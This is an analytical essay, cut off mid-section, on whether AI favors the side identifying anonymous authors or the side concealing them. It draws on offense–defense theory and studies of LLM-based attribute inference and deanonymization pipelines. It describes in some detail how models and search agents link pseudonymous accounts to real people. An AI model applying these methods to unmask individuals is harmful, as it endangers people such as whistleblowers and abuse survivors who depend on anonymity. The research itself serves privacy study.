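# Does AI Favor Attackers or Defenders in Contests over Anonymity and Authorship?

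## What is being contested, and who counts as the attacker?

Deanonymization is linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text, account or record to the person behind it, or to another account of the same person. Journalists, police officers, private detectives and jealous ex-partners have long done it by hand. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of this work. They can also rewrite a text to make its author harder to trace, so it is not obvious whether AI gives more help to people trying to find out who wrote something or to people trying to keep that hidden. Offense–defense theory, which studies whether attack or protection is easier in a given contest and how that changes with investment, offers a way to frame this question.

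In an invented case, a woman posts on a public forum as "quietreed". Over three years she mentions, in different threads, that she works as a hospital pharmacist, lives in Leeds and restores old accordions. Many people fit each description, but very few fit all three. Suppose Leeds has about 500,000 adults, of whom one in 2,000 is a hospital pharmacist and one in 5,000 restores accordions. That makes 250 pharmacists. If they are as likely as anyone else to restore accordions, the expected number who do is 250 divided by 5,000, or 0.05. Anyone who comes across a Leeds hospital pharmacist who restores accordions has almost certainly found quietreed.

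### What a text gives away

Quietreed's posts contain two kinds of evidence about who she is. The first is the details she mentions, such as the pharmacy, the city, the accordions, and smaller things like a complaint about a particular bus route. The second is her writing style. She may write "whilst" where others write "while", never use a semicolon, and open every other paragraph with "Anyway". Stylometry identifies authors by measurable habits like these. It relies on features that writers seldom notice in themselves, such as punctuation, sentence structure and function words (small grammatical words like "is" and "that").

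Writing style can help identify an author even when the subject matter offers no clues. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), a survey of the field, describes a 2002 experiment in which Baayen and colleagues had eight Dutch students with similar schooling write nine pieces each on the same topics. Given a new piece and two possible authors, a statistical method picked the right student more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

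Usually the two kinds of evidence work together. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models single texts and asked who had written them. One was a signed review of a paper for *Nature Sustainability*. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the reviewer correctly with a stated confidence of 27%. Its explanation cited the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's reading of how income relates to happiness over the long run, and British spelling with faintly non-native syntax. According to the explanation, only a few people would have the specialist reading, and the spelling and phrasing ruled out most of them. The explanation may not match how the model reached its answer, but a human detective could have reasoned the same way.

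Researchers divide identification into several tasks. Authorship attribution means naming the author of a text, either from a list of candidates or, as in the test by Desai and colleagues, without one. The candidate pool is the set of people or accounts searched for a match, and its size strongly affects accuracy. According to the 2023 survey, older stylometric methods found the right author over 90% of the time among 50 candidates and over 20% of the time among 100,000.

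The same survey estimates what stylometry might have achieved in a real lawsuit. Machine Zone, a mobile game company in Silicon Valley, sued the anonymous author of a hostile review on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers. Glassdoor refused to reveal the author, and the company never tried stylometry. The survey used 17 writers from a research collection to stand in for the staff, with about 6,500 words from each, and treated a held-back sample by one of them as the review. A simple program that compared the frequencies of function words ranked the true author first and assigned them a probability of about 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a blind guess, which is enough to give an investigator a lead but far from proof.

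Authorship verification is the narrower task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. For example, someone might want to know whether quietreed also posts as "oldbellows" on a folk music site, without yet trying to learn her name. Attribute inference means deducing facts that a text does not state. If quietreed writes that she sat her university finals in the summer after the Channel Tunnel opened, a reader can infer her age to within a year or two. Models are good at this. United Nations University's *Privacy-Invasive Inference Capabilities of Large Language Models Uncovered* describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 worked out from a single line of text that its author lived in Melbourne. Each inferred fact narrows the pool of candidate authors, which makes attribution easier.

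The protective side has two techniques, one for each kind of evidence. Anonymization removes or blurs the facts that point to a person. Quietreed could turn her three facts into "I work in healthcare in the north of England and repair old instruments". This reduces the text's utility, meaning how much of its meaning and usefulness survives, since a reader who wanted advice about accordions will now pass her by. Obfuscation leaves the facts alone and rewrites the text to disguise the style. In the Machine Zone example, the researchers used translation software to turn the sample into German and back into English. This changed only a handful of words, but the true author dropped from first place to third. Third out of 17 would still put the author on a short list, and a single sample is thin evidence of how much protection obfuscation gives.

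Quietreed would need both techniques. If she only makes her reference to Leeds vaguer, someone can still compare her style, including her "whilst" and her "Anyway", with that of other accounts. A web search may be enough to identify her if she disguises her style but still mentions the accordions.

### Right answers, wrong answers and no answer

Suppose a system receives 100 pseudonymous accounts whose owners are all in the candidate pool. It names an owner for 50 of them, 45 correctly, and gives no answer for the other 50. Precision is the share of answers that are right, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Recall is the share of findable targets that the system identified correctly, here 45 out of 100, or 45%.

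Neither number means much alone. A system that answers once, correctly, and abstains 99 times has a precision of 100% and a recall of 1%. If the first system had to name somebody for all 100 accounts, it might get 60 right, making both its precision and recall 60%. Its recall would be higher, but it would name 40 wrong people instead of five. Most systems attach a confidence score to each answer, so whoever runs one can adjust the balance between precision and recall by choosing the score below which it gives no answer. A fair comparison therefore measures recall at a fixed precision. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports its results this way, mostly at 90% and 99% precision.

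The example made a generous assumption, which is that every account's owner is in the pool. Real investigators rarely know that. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the correction:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner is in the pool. T is the share of those accounts that the system matches to the right person, and M is the share it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of the other accounts, whose owners are not in the pool, that the system matches to someone.

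If we add 900 accounts whose owners are not in the pool, π becomes 0.1. If the system names somebody for just 1% of them, that adds nine false names, and precision falls from 90% to 45 out of 59, or about 76%. If it names somebody for 10% of them, precision falls to 32%, and about two out of three people on the list have nothing to do with the accounts. Recall stays at 45% in both cases. A precision figure therefore holds only for a mix of accounts similar to the one researchers tested.

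### Why pseudonyms used to protect people

Researchers knew well before language models that a few ordinary facts can identify a person. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes buying the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. The list gave voters' names, addresses, zip codes, birth dates and genders. Many states were then collecting hospital records and sharing or selling copies, which often included the last three fields but no names. Anyone with both lists could match names to hospital records if those three fields were distinctive enough. In Cambridge they were, since two genders, five zip codes and a century of birth dates make 365,000 combinations, and the city had 54,805 voters.

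Sweeney estimated from summary tables of the 1990 census that the combination of zip code, birth date and gender was likely to be unique for 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million). The share fell to 53% when she used town instead of zip code, and to 18% when she used county. Golle repeated the estimate with 2000 census data in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63% for the zip code version.

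Tastes can identify people as well as demographics can. In October 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for a better recommendation algorithm and published about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 subscribers for contestants, with the names removed. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much an outsider would need to know about a subscriber to find their record. Their algorithm scored every record against the outsider's knowledge and gave more weight to films that few people had rated, since a shared taste for an obscure film is stronger evidence of a match than a shared taste for a blockbuster. It then compared the best record with the runner-up and reported no match if the gap was too small. This option mattered because Netflix had published only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so the right one was often missing.

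Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the Netflix records, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. In a trial, Narayanan and Shmatikov searched for the private Netflix records of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database, where people rate films in public. They found two matches, one 28 standard deviations clear of the next candidate and the other 15. No one could confirm the matches from outside, and the sample was too small to estimate how many people were exposed. But the first record alone contained its owner's ratings of political and religious films, which the public profile had not revealed.

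Most pseudonymous forum users nonetheless stayed hidden. These attacks needed data in tables, with a column for birth date or for each film, and forum posts are unstructured text. A person had to read the posts, notice the clues and follow them up, and Lermen and colleagues point out that skilled investigators reserved this work for high-value targets.

American law calls the protection that comes from this sort of inconvenience "practical obscurity". The U.S. Supreme Court took up the phrase in 1989, in a case about journalists who had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family company a state commission had linked to organized crime. The journalists argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to lose, because arrests and convictions are public events. The Court disagreed. It saw a vast difference between records that someone might dig out of courthouses and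 police stations around the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information", and it held that the summary was exempt from disclosure. European judges have reasoned similarly. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Google to delist a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt, although the notice was public.

Quietreed had the same protection without a court ruling. A competent investigator could probably have found her in a day or two, but nobody had a reason to spend the time. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* that "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation". The protection was never complete, since data brokers compile consumer profiles and face-search services index photographs from across the web. It is now in doubt because Paleka and colleagues found that AI agents match professional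 investigators at an eighteenth of the cost.

### Who attacks and who defends

In quietreed's case, it seems clear who the attacker is. Lermen and colleagues list similar threats: someone may publish the name behind an account (doxxing), a stalker who knows a victim's name may search for the victim's hidden account, or an adversary may combine one person's scattered accounts into a single profile. In all of these, the attacker tries to identify someone and the defender tries to conceal an identity. The defender's safety may depend on staying anonymous, as with the whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse whom Desai and colleagues mention.

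Suppose instead that a government runs forty accounts that pose as ordinary citizens of a neighboring country and argue about its election. Investigators compare the accounts' phrasing and their mistakes about places and local habits, and try to show that one office writes them all. They are doing verification and attribute inference, just as the stalker did, but here the people running the covert accounts are the attackers, and the investigators are defending the accounts' readers. The propagandists will use obfuscation, as a whistleblower would. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has one program that builds both attribution tools for use against malicious information campaigns and privacy tools for authors whom attribution would endanger.

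The parties to a case sometimes disagree about who the attacker is. Machine Zone said an anonymous Glassdoor reviewer had harmed it by leaking confidential information, while Glassdoor said it was defending the right to speak anonymously. A trial court ordered Glassdoor to help identify the reviewer, but an appeals court reversed the order. A stylometric program would have been equally accurate whichever court was right.

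"Attacker" and "defender" are poor labels for the two sides. More neutral names are the identifying side, for whoever tries to establish who wrote a text or who is behind an account, and the concealing side, for whoever tries to prevent that. A stalker and a police force both belong to the identifying side, and a whistleblower and a propagandist both belong to the concealing side. A new model that raises recall at 90% precision helps the identifying side. Whether it makes people safer depends on who runs the model and whom they are looking for, which recall does not measure.

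## What does offense–defense theory predict for contests over identity?

Offense–defense theory grew out of the study of war, where it is usually clearer who is attacking. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked why countries that want only to be safe so often threaten one another. Jervis argued that part of the answer is whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. If taking it is easier, a nervous country has reason to arm heavily and strike early, and so do its neighbors. If holding it is easier, each country can protect itself without alarming the others much. Governments can misjudge which situation they are in. Many European leaders entered the First World War expecting attackers to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders a large advantage.

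Jervis asked separately how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends and whether moving first is an advantage. Later theorists worked mostly on spending. Timing also matters in contests over identity, but there the advantage comes from moving last.

### Measuring the balance

Sean Lynn-Jones (1995) expressed the offense–defense balance as a ratio. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a state that spends $1 million on defense, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, used a similar ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that the difference in wording matters. On Lynn-Jones's definition, if $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, then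 $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition allows the ratio to change as the defender spends more. Both definitions still treat an attack as either a success or a failure.

Garfinkel and Dafoe start instead from what economists call a contest success function:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is what the attacker invests and D is what the defender invests. S measures how well the attack goes, and E[S] is its expected value, the average over many attempts. S might be the area captured in a war, or the number of accounts the attacker correctly links to their owners in a contest over identity. Investment can mean money or capability, such as the number of armored divisions or the quality of a model.

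They derive two metrics from this function. Ratio-for-success fixes the result and measures what it costs:

ratio-for-success = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

S* is the level of success the attacker wants, and the denominator is the smallest investment that achieves it against a defender who invests D. In Lynn-Jones's example the ratio is 1/3. Garfinkel and Dafoe put the defender's investment in the numerator so that a larger number means an easier attack.

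Success-from-a-ratio fixes the relative spending and measures the result:

success-from-a-ratio = F(D / R*, D)

R* is the defender's investment divided by the attacker's. When R* is 1, the two sides invest equally, and the formula gives the attacker's expected success at each level of spending.

Both metrics depend on D, so the balance can shift when both sides double their budgets, even though the ratio between the budgets stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this scaling. It is the part of the theory most relevant to AI, because better models tend to reach both sides of a contest.

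### Why growth can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest case is a ground invasion. The defender has to hold a front with ten possible points of attack and does not know which the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly. Each defending soldier at a point cancels out two attackers. One unit is the largest number of troops that can usefully crowd into one point.

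If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to a single point, where the defender has a tenth of a unit. The attacker loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With two units each, the attacker strikes at two points and gets a total of 1.2 through. With three units each, the total is again 1.2, and with four it falls to 0.8. With five, the defender has half a unit at every point, enough to stop the largest force that can attack there, so nothing gets through.

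Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive. At low spending, the attacker exploits places that the defender covers thinly, which they call gap exploitation. But the front has a limited length, so a defender who keeps spending eventually covers all of it, which they call defensive saturation. They suggest France in 1940 as an example. The Maginot Line, a string of French fortifications, did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and the German army went around it. If both countries had spent twice as much, France would plausibly have done better.

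The same pattern appears in their model of software flaws. A flaw that the developers do not know about, called a zero day, is useful to a hacker only until the developers find it too and repair it. Suppose a program has N flaws, both sides search at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw. The expected number of zero days the hacker ends up with is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The number of flaws a hacker can use is the number the hacker finds multiplied by the share of those that the developers missed. When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the hacker can use nearly all of them. When both search thoroughly, the hacker can use almost none, because the developers have found nearly all the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this model to AI by treating a better search tool as an increase in both sides' investment. They expect automated search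 to help hackers for a while and developers in the end, if the tools become good enough to find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

Four conditions together are enough to produce OD-scaling:

- Full defense of a point defeats an attack on that point.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker gets through somewhere.
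- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping the missile it aims at, ten interceptors facing ten missiles let through two on average, and a hundred facing a hundred let through twenty. Interceptors can't form a solid wall around a ship, because they would start to hit one another before there were enough of them. So when both sides spend more, more missiles get through.

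AI may also help defenders first and attackers later. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, concluded that AI had until then mostly helped the defenders of computer networks, but that more autonomous models might tip the balance toward attackers.

### Holes and forgeries

The economist Tom Cunningham has sketched four stylized contests in which both sides get better AI, and the same side does not always gain the advantage. In one, both sides look for holes and the defender can plug any it finds. Better search favors the defender, since the holes eventually run out. In another, the defender can watch holes but not plug them. Better search favors the attacker, because the number of known holes grows while the defender's attention stays fixed.

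The other two contests are about forgery. Both sides have a detector that inspects an item and gives an imperfect signal of whether it is genuine. Better detectors help the buyer when the question is about the item itself, such as the quality of a bale of wool, and a perfect detector catches every bad bale. But if the question is about a fact outside the item, such as whether a letter really dates from 1780, the forger can run the detector on each draft and correct whatever looks wrong, so a perfect detector would allow a perfect forgery.

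Hiding one's identity involves several of these at once. Quietreed, the invented pharmacist in Leeds, plugs a hole when she deletes her city's name from a post before publishing it. She can at best watch the holes left by her posts from the last three years. She may know that one mentions her bus route, but other people may have copied it, so all she can do is avoid adding anything that would make it more revealing.

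Disguising her style is closer to forgery, since she is presenting her own text as if somebody else might have written it. Who wrote a text is a fact about its history, so it lies outside the text, like the date of the letter. In principle, a better stylometric detector would therefore help her, because it would show her which habits still gave her away. This is the theory's most hopeful prediction for the concealing side, but it depends on her having a detector as good as her opponent's and on her opponent not getting a better one later. The wool case hardly applies, because the identifying side cares who wrote the text, not whether it is any good.

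Cunningham guesses that AI will help employers identify workplace leakers more than it will help leakers hide. One reason would be that employers have their employees' old emails.

### Ten cues

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between new and old text. Suppose quietreed writes a new post that contains ten telling cues, such as a place name, a piece of hospital jargon or an unusual turn of phrase. The identifying side notices each cue with probability p. Before publishing, quietreed runs the post through a model that removes each cue with the same probability p, independently of what the identifying side notices. As models improve, p rises for both sides.

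The identifying side can use a cue if it found the cue and quietreed missed it, which happens with probability p(1 − p). The expected number of usable cues is therefore 10p(1 − p). This is Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for software flaws, with N equal to 10 and both sides investing 10p. The expected number rises from 0.9 when p is 0.1 to 2.5 when p is 0.5, then falls back to 0.9 when p is 0.9, so the contest over the new post shows OD-scaling.

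Ratio-for-success behaves the same way. Suppose the identifying side wants one usable cue. If quietreed's model removes one cue in ten, the identifying side must be able to notice 1.11 of the ten. If the model removes five, they must be able to notice two, and if it removes nine, they must be able to notice all ten. The ratios of cues removed to cues they must be able to notice are 0.9, 2.5 and 0.9.

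Now add ten more cues in posts she has already published, which nobody can remove. The identifying side finds 10p of them.

| p | Usable cues in the new post | Usable cues in old posts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 9.9 |

With the old posts included, every improvement in the models favors the identifying side. Quietreed's care still helps her, since at p = 0.9 the total would be 18 if she removed nothing. But her old posts break two of the conditions for OD-scaling. She cannot defend a cue that is already public, so no amount of effort lets her cover everything.

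### Testing the assumptions

The example assumes that the two sides notice cues independently, which is doubtful if both use the same few commercial models. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that overlap between the two sides' discoveries favors the defender, and they think highly optimized tools may overlap more than human searchers do. Lohn (2025), who studies AI and cyber conflict at Georgetown University, contrasts two extremes for a strong defending system that has found a million attack techniques and a weak attacking system that has found a thousand. If both drew their techniques at random from a large pool, the defender will probably lack some of the attacker's thousand. If the stronger system finds everything the weaker one finds and more, the defender will have all of them.

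Suppose quietreed's model notices exactly the same cues as the identifying side's model. Her new post then leaks nothing, whatever the value of p. The totals become 1, 5 and 9, all from old posts, and they still rise as models improve. Overlap between the models' cues removes the hump in the curve for new text but does not reduce the larger leak from old posts.

A second assumption is that the two sides use equally good models. This may be true on the day quietreed publishes, but the post stays online and models keep improving. If she cleaned it with a model that removes half of the ten cues, and two years later somebody reads it with a model that detects 90% of them, the expected number of usable cues is 10 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 4.5, up from 2.5 on the day she posted. Even if the later model detects every cue that hers did, the expected number only falls to four.

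Garfinkel and Dafoe's models have one round, in which both sides make all their investments at once. They suspect that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, though they have not explored this in depth. Their guess is reasonable for software, because developers can repair a flaw years after releasing a program. But Quietreed cannot repair a post that someone has copied, which can happen as soon as she publishes it.

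The example also assumes that she is willing to remove any cue she notices. Suppose she wants advice about her accordions, so two of the ten cues are the subject of the post and have to stay. The number of usable cues in the new post is then 2p + 8p(1 − p), which is 0.92, 3 and 2.52 at the three values of p. The number still rises and then falls, but it falls no further than two, even with perfect models on both sides, so she can reach full saturation only by posting nothing.

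### Different opponents, different balances

In G&D's account of invasion, a breakthrough at one point is enough to do damage, but a single cue seldom identifies anyone. If each usable cue shrinks the candidate pool to a tenth of its size, a stranger searching among a million people needs six cues, while a colleague who suspects that the person is one of a hundred hospital employees needs two.

At p = 0.5, with no old posts, the stranger has about a 2% chance of getting the six usable cues they need from the new post, while the colleague, who needs only two, has about a 76% chance. At p = 0.9 the stranger has practically no chance, and the colleague still has about 23%. The text and the models are the same in both cases, yet quietreed is safe from the stranger and exposed to the colleague. Old posts matter so much because they can move the stranger past the six-cue threshold. With ten old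 cues added, the stranger's chance rises from 2% to about 83% at p = 0.5, and it is over 99% at p = 0.9.

Results like these support Lohn's argument that it is probably neither feasible nor useful to define a single offense–defense balance. In cyber conflict, the balance might refer to the money each side spends, the damage attacks do, the influence a threat confers or the inconvenience of staying safe, and these can favor different sides. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors the attacker and nine that it favors the defender, and found that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. He thinks it is more useful to ask which way a new technology shifts the current balance.

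An essay on the blog The Course Correct adds that improving one balance can worsen another. It imagines a country that walls off its borders to keep out one neighbor's army. A second neighbor has always been afraid to release a disease because it might spread back to its own people, and the walls remove that fear. Quietreed could make a similar mistake by moving to a small private forum. Strangers could no longer search her posts, but the remaining readers would include more people who know her, and her candidate pool would shrink to the membership list.

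Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, see more of a general tendency toward offense. They regard AI systems as broadly neutral between attack and defense, and say that one system can favor offense in one field and defense in another. But they argue that harmful uses are often easier to build and deploy, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting against every weakness, and protection has to keep adapting as threats change.

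Quietreed's position fits this description. A stalker needs only a handful of cues, which can come from anywhere. Quietreed has to be careful in every post on every site, and she also depends on other people to be careful, such as the forum's operators and the friends who reply to her by her first name.

The description fits less well when the concealing side is the one doing harm. Corsi and colleagues define offensive uses as those that put society at more risk, so on their definition a propaganda office that runs forty false accounts is on the offensive. Yet the office must keep forty life stories consistent, while investigators need only a few slips, so the identifying side again has the advantage of having to find just one gap. Unlike quietreed, the office can drop an exposed account and open another. The new account has no old posts, so only the OD-scaling of the new text applies to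 it, unless something else links it to the office.

Researchers disagree about how this applies to cyberattacks. In work that Garfinkel and Dafoe cite, Jon Lindsay suggested that the costs of attacking anonymously and of tracing attackers may scale in a way that ultimately favors the victims, who are trying to identify their attackers. Lohn finds it unclear whether AI will help or hinder tracing. If many hackers use similar AI tools, they will leave fewer personal traces. But motives, infrastructure and intercepted messages will remain as evidence, and AI may be good at combining them.

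### Where the theory needs evidence

OD-scaling depends on a limited number of cues. A program has a fixed amount of code, and it is at least plausible that good tools could find most of its flaws. The number of identifying cues in a paragraph is harder to determine because it depends on what else the reader knows. A complaint about a late bus reveals little about its author until someone can check it against timetables and a few thousand other complaints. Suppose models can draw on 10 cues in a post when p = 0.5, and better models can draw on 30 by the time p reaches 0.9. The expected number of usable cues then rises slightly, from 2.5 to 30 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 2.7, instead of declining in the concealing side's favor.

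Whether anyone can protect past text matters as much. Suppose quietreed checks her old posts with the same model, and half of her deletions come before anyone has made a copy. The total number of usable cues, old and new, is then 6.25 at p = 0.5 and 5.85 at p = 0.9. Deletion that works only half the time is enough to make the total fall again at high p. If deletion hardly ever works, better models favor the identifying side over almost the whole range of p.

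Who moves last also matters. The identifying side can reexamine the same text with each new model, while the concealing side mostly has to rely on the model it had when it published. If quietreed's model removed nine of the ten cues in each post, even a perfect reader years later would find only one cue per post. But she posts often, and after twenty posts that reader would have twenty cues.

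## How well can AI link an anonymous account to a person?

To identify quietreed, an investigator has to notice the cues in her posts and then find the one person who fits them. Models could notice the cues long before they could find the person.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how well models infer personal details from cues in people's writing. They sampled 520 profiles from Reddit forums where people tend to reveal such details. They spent about 112 hours reading the comments and recording what they could work out about each person's age, sex, education, job, income, location, birthplace and relationship status. Then they gave the comments to nine models. Where the researchers were reasonably sure of their own answer, the first guess of the best model, GPT-4, matched it 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched it 95% of the time. GPT-4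 did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%). In the Melbourne example mentioned earlier, which comes from this study, the commenter had complained about waiting to make a "hook turn", a traffic maneuver associated with that city.

The 85% measures agreement with careful human readers, since nobody asked the Reddit users whether the answers were true. But GPT-4 was at a disadvantage in the comparison, because it saw only the text, while the researchers could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine on the harder cases.

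An attacker who knows that quietreed is a woman in Leeds with a pharmacy degree still has to find her name. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of four AI agents that extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85–92% accuracy, but the researchers had to search LinkedIn by hand to match a profile to a real person. Lermen and colleagues automated that step as well.

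### An agent with a search engine

Testing deanonymization on people who are hiding could expose them to harm, and researchers often couldn't confirm the results. Lermen and colleagues therefore worked mostly with people who had identified themselves. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each user's posts and removed details that would lead straight to the person, such as personal web addresses and social media handles. It kept employers, universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues. An AI agent that could search the web then tried to identify the person from the summary.

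The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, for a precision of 90%. It gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost one to four dollars.

The agent did less well in two smaller tests on Reddit. It found 13 of 25 academics whose usernames had contained their real names and named the wrong person for five others, a precision of 72%. It found nine of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn address while asking for résumé advice, and gave one wrong answer. Lermen and colleagues suggest that many people in the second group had discussed software jobs too generally to be identified. With groups this small, a few more errors would change the precision figures a lot.

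### A pipeline in four stages

The agent's results give only one precision and one recall figure, with no way to trade recall for precision, and it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a system that looks for matches in a fixed pool of candidates in four stages, which they call Extract, Search, Reason and Calibrate.

In the Extract stage, a model reads someone's posts and writes a short profile. Quietreed's profile would mention the hospital pharmacy, Leeds, the accordions and perhaps a dozen smaller things. This step lets the attack use ordinary forum posts, whereas the Netflix attack needed data in tables.

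Search turns each profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A computer can quickly compare quietreed's numbers with those of everyone in the pool and keep a shortlist of the closest. The comparison is crude, so a pharmacist in Bradford who repairs violins might match quietreed more closely than quietreed's own LinkedIn page, which doesn't mention instruments.

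In the Reason stage, a more capable model reads the shortlist and picks the candidate most likely to be the same person. For example, it may detect that the Bradford pharmacist qualified ten years too late. In some tests, it can also reject the whole shortlist, and another model checks its choice.

Calibrate attaches a confidence score to each proposed match. The score can be a number from the checking model, or it can come from a tournament in which a model repeatedly compares two proposed matches and picks the more plausible one, until all the matches are ranked.

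Lermen and colleagues tested the pipeline on two problems. In the first, they took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, after removing direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. A stalker looking for a known victim's hidden account would also search from person to account. In the second, they took 5,000 Reddit users and split each user's history into an earlier and a later part, with a year's gap between them. The system had to match each earlier part to its later one in a pool of 10,000 later parts, half of which belonged to other people.

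The researchers compared the pipeline with versions of Narayanan and Shmatikov's method. The LinkedIn version matched people on 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. The Reddit version matched them on the forums they had posted in. Both gave more weight to rare features.

| Recall | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 90% precision | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 99% precision | Split Reddit histories, 90% precision | Split Reddit histories, 99% precision |
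| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and Search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With Reason | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With Reason and tournament | not used | not used | 67.3% | 38.4% |

In the Reddit test, Search put the right person on its shortlist of 15 about 80% of the time. Knowing when to trust a match was harder. Similarity between embeddings was little better than chance at separating targets who had a match in the pool from those who had none. Adding Reason improved the choice of candidate, but confidence still depended on embedding similarity, and recall at 99% precision rose only from 16.0% to 20.3%. Ranking the matches by tournament nearly doubled that recall. In the LinkedIn test, the Reason row already includes the checking model's confidence score, which probably explains much of the jump from 4.4% to 45.1%.

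A tournament needs many targets to compare with one another, so it would suit a government trying to identify everyone on a platform better than a stalker with one victim. When Lermen and colleagues tried a tournament on a third problem, described below, it did worse than the checking model's own scores, possibly because a weaker model ran the tournament.

A few confident mistakes can greatly change the recall measured at 99% precision. A recall of 45.1% means about 445 correct answers, which leaves room for only four wrong ones. Lermen and colleagues report a recall of 33.0% in their experiment on pool size, with the same number of candidates and the same precision.

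The older method scored near zero, but it was designed for tables of ratings. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, compared it with AI agents on that kind of data, from Netflix. They gave each system a few of a subscriber's ratings, with errors added to the scores and dates, and asked for the matching record among 1,000. With eight ratings, the older method and an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 both succeeded about 99% of the time. With only two, the GPT-5 agent succeeded 79% of the time, the older method 56–60%, depending on its settings, and an agent running Claude 4.5 53%. A statistical method can therefore nearly match AI agents when there is enough data and it is already in a table. The large gap in the LinkedIn test comes largely from the models' ability to read ordinary writing.

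### Films in common

The third problem measured how much the number of shared details matters. Lermen and colleagues found 9,781 people who had posted during 2024 in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as a forum for horror fans. They treated each person's posts in the main forum as one account and their posts in the smaller ones as another. A model reduced each account to just a set of film reviews, estimating ratings from what the person had written.

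| Films mentioned in both accounts | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

Recall across all users was 8.5%, because nearly half of them had only one film in common between their two accounts. Narayanan and Shmatikov did far better with eight ratings, but they had the scores and approximate dates that Netflix recorded, and a remark like "great visuals" gives a model much less information. Still, someone who discusses films under two names becomes easier to link with each film they mention under both, even if they never say where they live or what they do.

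### Larger pools

A pool of 89,000 is small next to the whole internet. To see how size matters, Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with smaller samples of the Hacker News accounts. At 90% precision, the system found 68.3% of the targets among 1,000 accounts, 63.2% among 10,000 and 55.2% among 89,000. They fitted a line to the results:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

N is the number of accounts in the pool. Each tenfold increase in N lowers recall by about nine percentage points, so the formula predicts 45% recall among a million accounts and 27% among 100 million. A similar formula for the split Reddit histories predicts about 35% among a million.

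Lermen and colleagues rightly ask readers to allow large margins of error for the Reddit estimate. That line is fitted to only three pool sizes, and a million is a hundred times the largest, which was 10,000. The Hacker News line has more points and fits them to within about three and a half percentage points, but reaching a million still means extrapolating to a pool eleven times larger than any measured.

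There are also reasons why the real curve might bend. The Reason stage can choose only from the shortlist that Search supplies, so it can't identify the right account if Search leaves it out. Search on its own deteriorated faster, from 47.6% among 1,000 accounts to 26.6% among 89,000. A longer shortlist would help, at some extra cost. The difficulty also depends on who the additional people are. A million accounts from Brazil would make quietreed only slightly harder to find, while a few hundred pharmacists from Yorkshire might make it much harder. Hacker News users resemble one another more than people in general do, so a million random strangers could be easier to rule out than the line suggests.

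### When most accounts have no match

In all the results so far, every target had a match in the pool. When many targets have no match, precision falls, and the formula given earlier shows by how much.

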